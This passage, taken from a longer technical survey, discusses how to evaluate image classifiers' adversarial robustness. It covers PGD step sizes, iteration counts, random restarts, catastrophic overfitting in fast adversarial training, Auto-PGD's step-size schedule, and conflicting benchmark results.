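| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.674 |

If PGD was weak because it could not move far enough, larger steps should strengthen the attack until it can cover the largest budget, 0.3, and make little difference after that. The results fit this well. Raising α from 0.005 to 0.05 lowered average accuracy by 0.097, while doubling it to 0.1 lowered accuracy by only another 0.005. Once PGD could move far enough, it was stronger than FGSM, as expected.

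Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.1, which is enough to reach the edge at small budgets but not at large ones such as 0.3. Rajhans and Khawarev instead argue that clipping keeps PGD away from the edge at small budgets, and that the ten steps add up to the full ε at a budget of 0.3. But clipping a value that overshoots the edge leaves it exactly on the edge. They also describe the problem as specific to rescaled tabular data, but the limit on how far the steps can move an input is the same for images or any other data.

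One recommendation is to set the step size α to ε/T separately for each budget ε, where T is the number of steps. Scaling the step with the budget is good advice, because an attack that starts from the original input can move at most αT away from it. If α is fixed, raising ε beyond αT doesn't make the attack any stronger, so a plot of accuracy against budget levels off and the model appears to withstand larger and larger changes.

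However, a step of ε/T is too small. The total travel is then exactly ε, so the attack reaches the edge only if it starts from the original input and every step points the same way. From a random start, at most half of the coordinates can reach it. For budgets below 0.1, the recommended step is even smaller than the original 0.01. At a budget of 0.033, for example, it would cut the total travel from about 3ε to ε.

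The two-pixel example shows why an attack needs travel to spare. With a budget of 8 and six steps, ε/T is 1.33. The second value rises to 1.33 on the first step, then reverses and reaches only −5.33, for a gain in loss of 11.7. Six steps of 2, or of 3.33 (2.5ε/T), reach −8 and gain the maximum of 13.6. Rajhans and Khawarev didn't test ε/T itself, but their results also suggest that a longer travel is better. Their two strongest attacks travelled 1.67ε and 3.33ε at the largest budget, and more at smaller ones. At the largest budget, the 2.5ε/T rule would have given a step of 0.075, midway between their step sizes.

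### Sweeps with travel to spare

Once the total travel is long enough, the best step size depends on the norm and the model. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* compared six step sizes for PGD (ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75) on several models and budgets. Most of its attacks ran for 150 iterations, so even the smallest step gave a total travel of 2ε. On average, ε/10 worked best for L∞, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1.

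The paper doesn't explain why L2 and L1 attacks needed larger steps. Projection may be part of the reason, because at the edge of an L2 or L1 budget it cancels much of each step, so the image moves less than α. The L1 attack also changed only 1% or 10% of the coordinates per step, depending on the dataset, and may have needed larger steps to use its budget.

These sizes are averages, and a good average can hide large errors on individual models. Croce and Hein ran the cross-entropy PGD test described earlier on 43 L∞ models, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The total travel per run was 10ε with the smallest step and 200ε with the largest. The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 models, with AutoAttack's result for comparison. The budget is about 8/255 for all except the ensemble, which has a budget of 0.02.

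| Model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, the 2017 network | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| A cheaper form of adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 41.47% |
| An ensemble of networks trained to differ | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 1.02% |
| Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 36.64% |
| A defence that separates classes inside the network | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |
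| A model whose gradients are almost all zero | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |

Step sizes of ε/10 and ε/4 gave accuracies within 1 percentage point of each other on at least 38 of the 43 models. Accuracy under attack was higher with the 2ε step than with ε/4 on 30 models, usually by about 1 point but by 11 points on the ensemble. It was lower on 12 models, by more than 1 point on seven of them.

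Step size can matter more with another loss. When Croce and Hein repeated the test with AutoAttack's loss based on gaps between class scores, one bilaterally trained model had an accuracy of 61.40% with steps of ε/10, 53.79% with ε/4 and 38.23% with 2ε. An evaluator who used only the smallest step size would have overstated that model's robustness by at least 23 percentage points.

Step size makes no difference if the gradient is zero, because the sign step then doesn't move the image. That is why the last model in the table has the same accuracy in every PGD column. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives another example, the model trained with a replacement for the usual loss. Its accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. Dividing the model's class scores by a million, which doesn't change its predictions, restored the gradients.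 The accuracy then fell to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2.

### Why a huge step sometimes wins

An L∞ budget of ε confines each coordinate to an interval of width 2ε, so a step of 2ε takes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval, wherever it was before. Ignoring the limits of the valid pixel range, each new image is therefore a corner of the allowed set, with every coordinate changed by exactly +ε or −ε. The signs of the gradient at that corner determine which corner the attack tries next. In Croce and Hein's test, 100 steps from each of five starts could try up to 500 corners per image.

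This is a crude way to search a smooth loss because the attack can't adjust a few coordinates without changing the others, or stop at a peak inside the interval. These limitations probably explain why it did worse on the 2017 network and most others.

On a distorted loss with many small peaks, a very large step can work better than smaller ones. Suppose a coordinate starts at 0 with a budget of 8, and the loss rises to a low peak at 1, falls until 3, and then climbs to a much higher peak at 8. Steps of 0.8 move the coordinate to 0.8, then 1.6, then back to 0.8, so it stays around the low peak. Steps of 2 alternate between 2 and 0, because the slope at 2 points back. A step of 16 is clipped to 8, which is the high peak. This works because the slope at 0 happens to point toward the high peak, but an attack that tries hundreds of corners needs only one to succeed.

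Croce and Hein describe PGD with a step as large as 2ε as an "informed random search". They think the defences it beats have probably changed the loss so that ordinary gradient steps no longer work well. Their data support this. On all seven models where 2ε beat ε/4 by more than 1 point, accuracy under AutoAttack was at least 13 points lower than under PGD with the ε/4 step, so ordinary PGD had badly overstated their robustness.

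If the 2ε step produces a clearly stronger attack than the smaller steps, that is therefore a strong sign that the gradients are misleading. The robustness estimate can still be too high when it doesn't, because PGD with ε/4 overstated robustness by more than 10 points on four other models where the three step sizes gave nearly identical results. Using the 2ε step also does not fix the evaluation. On the feature-scattering model, it removed only about a third of the gap between the ε/10 result and AutoAttack's.

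Very small steps can be a poor choice too. Croce and Hein also ran 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on four adversarially trained models. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest steps, which took longer but didn't give better results. Small steps follow the loss closely but tend to climb the nearest peak. A fixed step size is a compromise between searching widely and settling precisely, so some attacks shrink the step during the run or, like *WITCHcraft* (2020), draw it at random.

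An evaluator who uses a fixed step can run PGD twice, once with ε/4 or ε/10 and once with 2ε, and count an image as robust only if it survives both runs. For the feature-scattering model, this gives a robust accuracy of at most 57.31%, compared with 66.79% from ε/4 alone. It takes up to twice the computation, but the second run can skip every image on which the first succeeded.

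## Choosing the number of steps and restarts

After choosing a step size α, an evaluator has to choose the number of steps in each run (T) and the number of random starts for each image (r). If every run fails on an image, the attack computes rT gradients for that image, so doubling either number roughly doubles the computation needed to test a robust model.

### Why accuracy falls quickly and then levels off

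If an attack tests for success after every step, running more steps can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. Most of the drop comes early. In the seven-step test by Yang and colleagues, accuracy under sign steps fell by 19 points between the first and third steps, but by less than 4 points over the next four steps.

Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps per image on twelve defended models. The median successful attack took three steps on eleven of the models and two on the other, while failed attacks used all 1,000. On the CIFAR-10 model trained with additional unlabelled images, PGD took about 13,000 steps in total on the 2,768 images where it succeeded and 6.2 million on the 6,201 where it failed.

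A few images need long runs. The fooled images on that model took a median of three steps and an average of 4.77. With an average this low, at most about 100 of them can have needed more than 100 steps, so raising T from 100 to 1,000 lowered the model's accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. Raising T from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by 0.01 points, and by at most 0.09 points on the six other CIFAR models in the comparison.

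An image's "steps to failure" is the step at which a model first misclassifies it, and an accuracy curve is a running count of these failures. Durgule compared this measure with the average loss on three copies of a small network that classifies clothing images. One copy was trained on unaltered images, and the other two on a mixture of unaltered images and PGD examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Durgule ran a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per copy. The normally trained copy mostly failed at the first step. The copy trained at 0.1 failed at steps spread over the run, and the copy trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly throughout.

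The evidence is weak for Durgule's conclusion that steps to failure clearly separate the two adversarially trained copies, while their average losses (0.388 and 0.440 at the last step) look alike despite very different robustness. The copies' robust accuracies differ greatly (8.35% and 68.24%) at a budget of 0.2, but the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the accuracies were similar (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar losses are expected. The study also covers only one small architecture and one dataset, and its 20-step attacks cannot distinguish a robust image from one that would fail at step 50.

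### Networks that resist only one step

The worst choice of T is 1, because a network trained on FGSM images can resist FGSM and still fail completely under PGD, as the network described earlier did. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that such networks can be fairly robust early in training and then lose all their robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a collapse it named "catastrophic overfitting".

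Whether it happens depends on details of the one-step attack used in training. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks trained with a budget of 8/255. The test attack took 50 steps of 2/255 from each of ten random starts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
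| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In the first and last rows, the training attack moves every value with a nonzero slope to the edge of the budget. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learns to resist only changes of that exact size. A step of 10/255 from a random point leaves 37.5% of the values short of the edge, so the network trains on a wider range of changes. When PGD attacked a collapsed network, its changes tended to lie between zero and the edge, a region that FGSM skips, which supports this explanation.

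The collapse is also fast. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and tested it repeatedly with ten-step PGD. Accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network remained robust to FGSM. Pan also compared two versions of a network saved 100 training batches apart during the collapse. Between them, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the single step no longer pointed towards the perturbations that PGD found.

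An attack with only a few steps can still overestimate robustness. After the collapse, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten steps broke the network. Three such steps can't reach the edge of an 8/255 budget from the original image, but this was also true before the collapse, so it doesn't explain the rise by itself. Pan attributes the rise to gradient masking, in which the loss becomes so flat around the image that short attacks stall. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with five steps on one batch of training images. This check takes little compute during training, but Pan's result shows that five steps may be barely enough.

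*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls the collapse a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, and *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under FGSM rising rapidly as accuracy under PGD drops to zero. Some networks trained with one-step attacks don't collapse. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that a network trained from scratch with ε = 8 collapsed, while fine-tuning a few parameters of a pretrained network stayed stable at budgets up to about 16 or 24, depending on the method. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the training method whether a network has collapsed, and have to test it with a multi-step attack.

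### What a flat curve can mean

If accuracy is the same after 50 steps and after 100, the runs may have converged to peaks of the loss, though other peaks within the budget may be higher. They may also be stuck because the gradient is zero. In either case, more steps of that size won't help, but a different start, step size or loss function might.

A third possibility is that the loss is still rising but hasn't yet risen enough to change the model's answer. The accuracy curve then looks flat before it falls again. Plotting the loss as well as the accuracy helps reveal this.

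A slow attack of this kind made one defence look much more robust than it was. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposes training a network to give similar logits to the two images in a pair, which in the adversarial version are an original image and an altered copy. The paper reports 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

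In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first ran the defence's evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, and this change alone lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of images as the attacker's target class. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

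The defence's creators told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks, so the gap between 27.9% and 0.6% may not be due to the attack alone. The fall between 20 and 100 steps is cleaner evidence, because it was measured on a single network. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss during the attack. The attack needed more steps to succeed on the network trained with logit pairing than on an undefended one, but both ended with roughly 0% accuracy at the full budget.

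### When a run starts repeating itself

A run can also stop making progress because it cycles between the same few points. Suppose an attack changes two pixel values by a and b, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, and the loss is −(a − 12)² − (b − 3)². The loss peaks at (12, 3), outside the budget. Starting from (0, 0), the attack moves through (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 2), then alternates between (8, 4) and (8, 2) until it runs out of steps. The first value stays at the limit of 8 because increasing it would still raise the loss, while the second keeps stepping past its best value of 3.

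The early stopping method of Doldo and colleagues relies on such repeats. In basic PGD, the current image alone determines the next one, because the same image always gives the same gradient, step and projection. A run that returns to an earlier image will therefore keep repeating the steps that followed it. The attack has already tested every image in this loop without success, so the run can never succeed.

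This proof depends on several conditions:

- The step size must stay fixed, since a different step from the same point could leave the loop.
- The attack must not use momentum, which adds part of the earlier steps to the current one. Two visits to the same point could then lead to different places.
- The model and the arithmetic must be deterministic. A random layer, or rounding that varies between runs, can change the sign of a slope close to zero and break the cycle.
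- The attack must test for success at every step, or it might overlook an adversarial example inside the loop.

With a fixed step size, a deterministic run must eventually revisit a point because it can reach only a finite number of them. If it starts at the original image with α = ε/4, and clipping to the pixel range has no effect, each value has only nine possible changes, from −ε to ε. A whole CIFAR-10 image still has 9³⁰⁷² possible combinations, so this guarantee is useless by itself. In practice, runs often start cycling much sooner. Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary of the perturbation budget. Most cycles on ImageNet models had two points, while cycles of four or more were more common on CIFAR.

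Detecting a cycle requires a record of the points visited. Storing 1,000 changes to a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 600 megabytes, so Doldo and colleagues reduce each change to a hash, a short numerical fingerprint. Two different changes could have the same hash and stop a run too soon, but accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all twelve models. The table shows six of these models, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

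| Dataset and model | Accuracy with or without cycle detection | Median steps on images never fooled, with detection | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 33 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 34 | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 82 | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 62.01% | 442 | 45.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 578 | 41.7% |
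| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.22% | 1,000 | 1.7% |

The number of steps fell by about 90% or more on eight of the twelve models. On the two CIFAR-100 models with the smallest savings, most runs reached the step limit without repeating, and the extra bookkeeping made the attack up to 2% slower. The savings are smaller when the limit is lower, but even with a limit of 100 steps, the attack needed 20% to 60% fewer steps on several models.

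A cycle means that one run has failed, but the image may not be robust. A different start, or a smaller step that doesn't overshoot the peak, may lead to an adversarial example. In the shortest cycle, the image doesn't move at all, because either every value is at a limit with its slope pointing outwards or some slopes are exactly zero. If this happens at the first step on many images, the attack has probably received no useful gradient, and stopping early saves computation but doesn't make the test valid.

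### How restarts find more adversarial examples

Each restart gives the attack another chance to fool an image. Suppose one run has probability p of fooling a certain image. The probability that at least one of r independent runs fools it is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

| Chance of success per run (p) | 10 starts | 100 starts | 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
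| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |

The images with the highest p are misclassified first, so accuracy falls quickly over the first few restarts and then flattens, just as it does with steps. A flat stretch can be misleading here too, because ten failed attack runs on an image are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26% per run.

Evaluators need to combine the runs image by image, as they would with different attacks, because reporting the average or the best run would overstate robustness. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles* shows how to count an image as robust only if it survives every run. The tutorial also describes a method that keeps, for each image, the altered version with the highest loss across all runs. With cross-entropy loss, this method can discard a successful attack, for the reason given earlier.

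Mosbach and colleagues' study of logit pairing shows how much restarts can matter. Besides the clean logit pairing described earlier, they tested logit squeezing, which penalises large logits and adds random noise to the images during training. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) presents this method, which needs no adversarial examples, as a possible replacement for adversarial training.

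The table shows accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images with a perturbation budget of 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network in the second row was trained on clean images, and adversarial images were used only for the pairing.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
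| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The step size and step count stayed the same, so the fall from 39.0% to 5.0% is due to restarts alone. About 340 of the 1,000 images survived the first long run but not all 10,000 runs. Restarts helped the attack because, on some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss, as histograms of the final losses for a clean logit pairing network show.

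Both the number of steps and their size may have contributed to the earlier fall from 70.6% to 39.0%. The attack took five times as many steps, and each was about 20 times as large, so its total travel rose from 1.3ε to 131ε. The table does not show how much of the 31.6-point fall came from each change, so the fall should not be attributed to the step count alone. Mosbach and colleagues also tried a grid of step sizes and step counts on MNIST and found that using larger steps and more iterations than was customary made the attack stronger.

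Shafahi and colleagues report 72.44% for a similar logit-squeezing network under 40 steps of PGD, close to the 70.6% in the table. The result was therefore reproducible, but both figures were far above the network's robust accuracy. Repeating a weak attack on a newly trained copy of a model tests whether the training method gives consistent results, but it doesn't test whether the attack is strong enough.

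Restarts also lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy, by 4.7 points. This is compatible with the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in which 100,000 starts per image found no unusually high peaks, because that experiment covered only five MNIST images. If 4.7% of images have rare successful starting points, there is a 79% chance that five random images include none of those images.

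On CIFAR-10, the weak attack even made the less robust model look more robust. With a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the logit-squeezing network had 27.0% accuracy after ten steps of size 2, and the adversarially trained network had 16.0%. After 100 steps of size 4, their accuracies were almost equal, at 7.0% and 7.6%. With 100 starts, accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 6.7% for adversarial training.

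Adversarial logit pairing did better in these tests than on ImageNet. It kept 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, more than adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of the network released with the original paper fell from 31.8% to 10.0% under a longer attack with larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 starts. Engstrom and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the method fails everywhere. Mosbach and colleagues found some benefit, but much less than the original paper claimed.

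### Dividing a fixed number of gradients

With 500 gradients per image, an evaluator can make one run of 500 steps, five of 100 or fifty of 10. Let p(T) be the probability that a run of T steps fools the model on a given image. At least one of two independent runs of T steps succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(T))², so a single run of 2T steps is better only if p(2T) exceeds this value. For example, if a 50-step run succeeds 30% of the time, two such runs succeed 51% of the time, and a 100-step run is better only if it succeeds more than 51% of the time.

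Once a run has stopped making progress, restarts are more useful than extra steps. A new start might succeed, while a run that has begun to cycle gains nothing from continuing. But restarts don't help if the runs are too short. If no ten-step run can reach an adversarial example, fifty such runs will fail too. With steps of ε/4, a run from the worst random start needs eight steps just to cross the perturbation budget from one side to the other, and more if it changes direction.

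On many defended models, it makes little difference how a fixed number of steps is divided among runs. For the CIFAR-10 model trained with additional unlabelled images, Doldo and colleagues measured 62.02% accuracy after one run of 500 steps. When they started a new run after each cycle, still with 500 steps in total, accuracy was 61.92%. Croce and Hein's five runs of 100 steps gave 61.86%. These results differ by at most 16 images out of 10,000. Restarting after a cycle could not help much here, because the median unsuccessful run took 442 steps to repeat, leaving few for a new run.

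Restarting helped more on the four CIFAR models whose runs cycled early, lowering accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points. But those runs would otherwise have stopped after a few dozen steps, so restarting took 11 to 14 times as many steps on the images that survived the attack. On the two models whose runs rarely cycled, accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher with restarts, a difference of one and three images.

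Wong and colleagues found that restarts made a similarly small difference on ImageNet. Increasing the number of starts from one to ten, with 50 steps each, lowered the accuracy of their four main networks by 0.03 to 0.14 points. It lowered the accuracy of other networks, trained with a faster version of an existing method, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. These reductions were small for ten times the computation, but restarts lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy by 34 points, and an evaluator cannot know in advance which kind of model is under test.

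A sensible first attempt is to run about 100 steps per start, stop each run when it succeeds or cycles, and use the remaining gradient computations for new starts on the surviving images. Running many more starts on a sample of those images shows whether restarts matter for the model. If ten starts succeed on many images where one start failed, other images probably have success rates so low that ten starts miss them too, and the accuracy measured after ten starts is likely still too high. A few longer runs on the same sample would show whether the attack needs more steps, which restarts alone would not reveal.

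PGD can overestimate robust accuracy on a well-behaved model even with 500 gradients per image. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with FGSM from random starts and one with PGD, and computed their exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 with mixed-integer programming, which is practical only for small networks. The exact accuracies were 96.8% and 96.7%, while PGD with 50 steps from each of ten starts gave 97.53% and 97.66%. The difference is at most 1 percentage point, but both networks had 99.2% clean accuracy, so only about 2.5% of the test images were classified correctly but vulnerable to attack, and PGD missed roughly a third of them.

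## Letting the attack set its own step size

A fixed step size is a compromise between searching widely and converging precisely. An attack that starts with large steps and shrinks them during the run can do both.

In the earlier example, a coordinate starts at 0 with a budget of 8, and small steps stay around a low peak at 1. This time, the loss climbs from position 3 to a much higher peak at 7, then falls slightly between 7 and 8, so steps of 16 alternate between 8 and −8. The table shows an attack that starts with steps of 16 and occasionally halves them, returning to its best point each time.

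| Step size | Points visited | Best point so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8, −8, 8, … | 8 |
| 8 | 0, 8, 0, … | 8 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 4, … | 8 |
| 2 | 6, 8, 6, … | 6 or 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |

The first large step reaches the right region, and the later ones move closer to the peak. A fixed step of 7 would have reached the peak immediately, but an evaluator can't know that in advance.

### Auto-PGD, line by line

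Croce and Hein built this idea into Auto-PGD (APGD), which halves its step size when progress is poor instead of following a fixed schedule. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, T. In the pseudocode below, clip brings a point back within both the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.

```
 1  α ← 2ε
 2  x₀ ← starting point within the budget
 3  x₁ ← clip(x₀ + α · sign(gradient of L at x₀))
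 4  best ← whichever of x₀ and x₁ has the higher loss
 5  for k = 1 to T − 1:
 6      z ← clip(xₖ + α · sign(gradient of L at xₖ))
 7      xₖ₊₁ ← clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))
 8      if L(xₖ₊₁) > L(best): best ← xₖ₊₁
 9      if k is a checkpoint and condition 1 or 2 holds:
10          α ← α/2
11          xₖ₊₁ ← best
12  return best
```

Line 1 sets the step size to 2ε, so the first step normally moves the image to a corner of the allowed perturbation region. Line 3 is an ordinary PGD step because the attack has no earlier step to build on.

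Lines 6 and 7 add momentum. The attack computes an ordinary step to z, goes three quarters of the way there, and adds a quarter of its previous move. Croce and Hein write α for the weight 0.75 and η for the step size, which is α here. If a coordinate's slope keeps the same sign, its moves settle at the full step, 0.75α + 0.25α. If the slope reverses after a full step, the next move is only half as long, because the old direction cancels part of the new one. A coordinate that keeps overshooting the same peak eventually alternates between two points 0.6α apart, compared with α for ordinary PGD. The second clip is needed because the momentum term can push the image out of the budget even when z is inside it.

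Lines 9 to 11 control the step size. At each checkpoint, the attack halves α if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and its highest loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects an attack that jumps back and forth across a peak, since only about half of its steps raise the loss. It would miss a cycle in which the loss rises four times and then falls once, because 80% of those steps raise the loss. The second condition detects that cycle because the highest loss stays the same.

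The checkpoints come at fixed fractions of the run, starting with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, followed by

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. Multiplying by T and rounding up gives the iteration numbers, which the table shows for T = 100.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to pass condition 1 | Step size if halved at every checkpoint |
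|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

After three halvings, the step size is ε/4, a common choice for fixed-step PGD. Auto-PGD cannot reach this size before iteration 57, so it spends more than half of the run on larger steps. The later checkpoints are closer together because it takes fewer iterations to tell whether small steps are working.

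Line 11 returns the attack to its best point whenever the step size falls. Without it, the attack would refine whichever point the last large step reached. The published pseudocode has no test for misclassification, so an implementation should add one after line 7, as in ordinary PGD.

The checkpoints depend on T, so a run of 100 iterations differs from the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run, whose first checkpoint comes at iteration 220. An evaluator therefore has to choose T before starting and cannot simply extend a run that looks too short. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with six values of T from 25 to 1,000 on four adversarially trained networks. The loss rose more slowly in the longer runs but ended higher.

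### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein's test of fixed step sizes on 43 models, described earlier, also included Auto-PGD. They compared it with PGD using fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack ran for 100 iterations from each of five starts. They repeated the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, a margin loss, and a margin loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores.

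| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD did at least as well as all six | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD | Average accuracy, best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| Scale-free margin | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

For all three losses, the best fixed setting on average was a step size of ε/4 with momentum. With cross-entropy, adding momentum at that step size lowered average accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so most of Auto-PGD's further gain of 0.84 points probably came from changing the step size and returning to the best point.

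Beating all six attacks is a demanding test because Auto-PGD must beat whichever fixed setting worked best on each model. With cross-entropy it did so on 32 models, counting two ties, but never by more than 2 points. In practice, an evaluator usually picks one setting beforehand. Compared with steps of ε/4 with momentum, Auto-PGD left a higher accuracy on only two of the 43 models, by 0.02 and 3.6 points. On another model, it left an accuracy of 4.48%, while the fixed setting left 13.33%.

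On 11 models, at least one fixed-step attack did better than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The difference was below 0.1 points on five and between 2 and 7 points on the other six. Plain PGD with steps of 2ε was the best attack on those six, probably because these defences distort the loss, as explained earlier. The table shows four of the six, all trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | ε/4 with momentum | 2ε | 2ε with momentum | Auto-PGD |
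|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.48% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.06% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% |
| Feature scattering | 66.50% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 58.23% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% |

Momentum seems to explain most of the difference, rather than Auto-PGD's rule of abandoning steps of 2ε after 22 iterations if they go badly. Fixed steps of 2ε with momentum never shrink, yet they did almost as poorly as Auto-PGD on these models. Suppose a coordinate has just jumped from −ε to ε and its slope reverses. Plain PGD sends it back to −ε, while the momentum formula sends it to 0, so the attack with momentum no longer searches only the corners.

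### A conflicting result from 2025

Doldo and colleagues reported that PGD with a fixed step is often a more powerful attack than Auto-PGD. They ran AutoAttack's implementation of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, using 100 iterations from each of five starts. Their fixed-step attack took up to 500 steps of ε/4 from one start and stopped early if it began to cycle.

| Dataset and model | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
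|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 62.02% | 69.35% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 70.09% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 58.38% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 45.02% | 56.48% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.30% | 51.01% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.46% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 48.41% |

Auto-PGD was slightly stronger on two models and nearly tied on a third. On the other four, it was weaker, leaving accuracy 7 to 11 points higher.

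Croce and Hein also tested the model in the first row. With the same budget of 8/255 and the same number of iterations, they measured 61.86% under fixed steps of ε/4 and 61.47% under Auto-PGD. Even a single run of 100 iterations left only 61.74%. The two papers' results for fixed-step PGD are within 0.2 points of each other, but their results for Auto-PGD differ by almost 8 points, or 788 of the 10,000 test images. Doldo and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and its cause is unknown.

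An independent test supports the lower figures. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran the parts of AutoAttack separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. One of their models appears to be the XCiT-L12 in the second row. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 40.0% to 40.3% of the images, depending on the settings, leaving an accuracy of about 60%. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the difference from 70.09% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Melis and colleagues also used less computation, averaging fewer than 200 forward and backward passes per image.

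For these two CIFAR-10 models, the evidence suggests that Auto-PGD is about as strong as fixed-step PGD and that the 2025 figures near 70% are too high. The attacks on the two CIFAR-100 models need to be re-run before anyone relies on the large gaps reported there.

Doldo and colleagues also object that fixed-step PGD in the 2020 comparison restarted only after every 100 iterations, not as soon as it began to cycle. But on the model trained with unlabelled images, restarting after each cycle still left robust accuracy at 61.92%, so earlier restarts wouldn't have changed the 2020 result.

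An evaluator can avoid depending on either attack alone by running both and combining their results image by image. If accuracy is several points higher under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, the first thing to check is the implementation.

### Ranking attacks at equal cost

Comparisons between attacks often use different models, budgets and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Each attack ran with its default settings and could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

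The benchmark measures how small a change each attack needs, rather than its success at one budget. Attacks such as PGD need a fixed ε, so Cinà and colleagues ran each of them at ten budgets per image, doubling or halving ε until they had one success and one failure and then narrowing the gap. They plotted accuracy against budget and computed

optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*),

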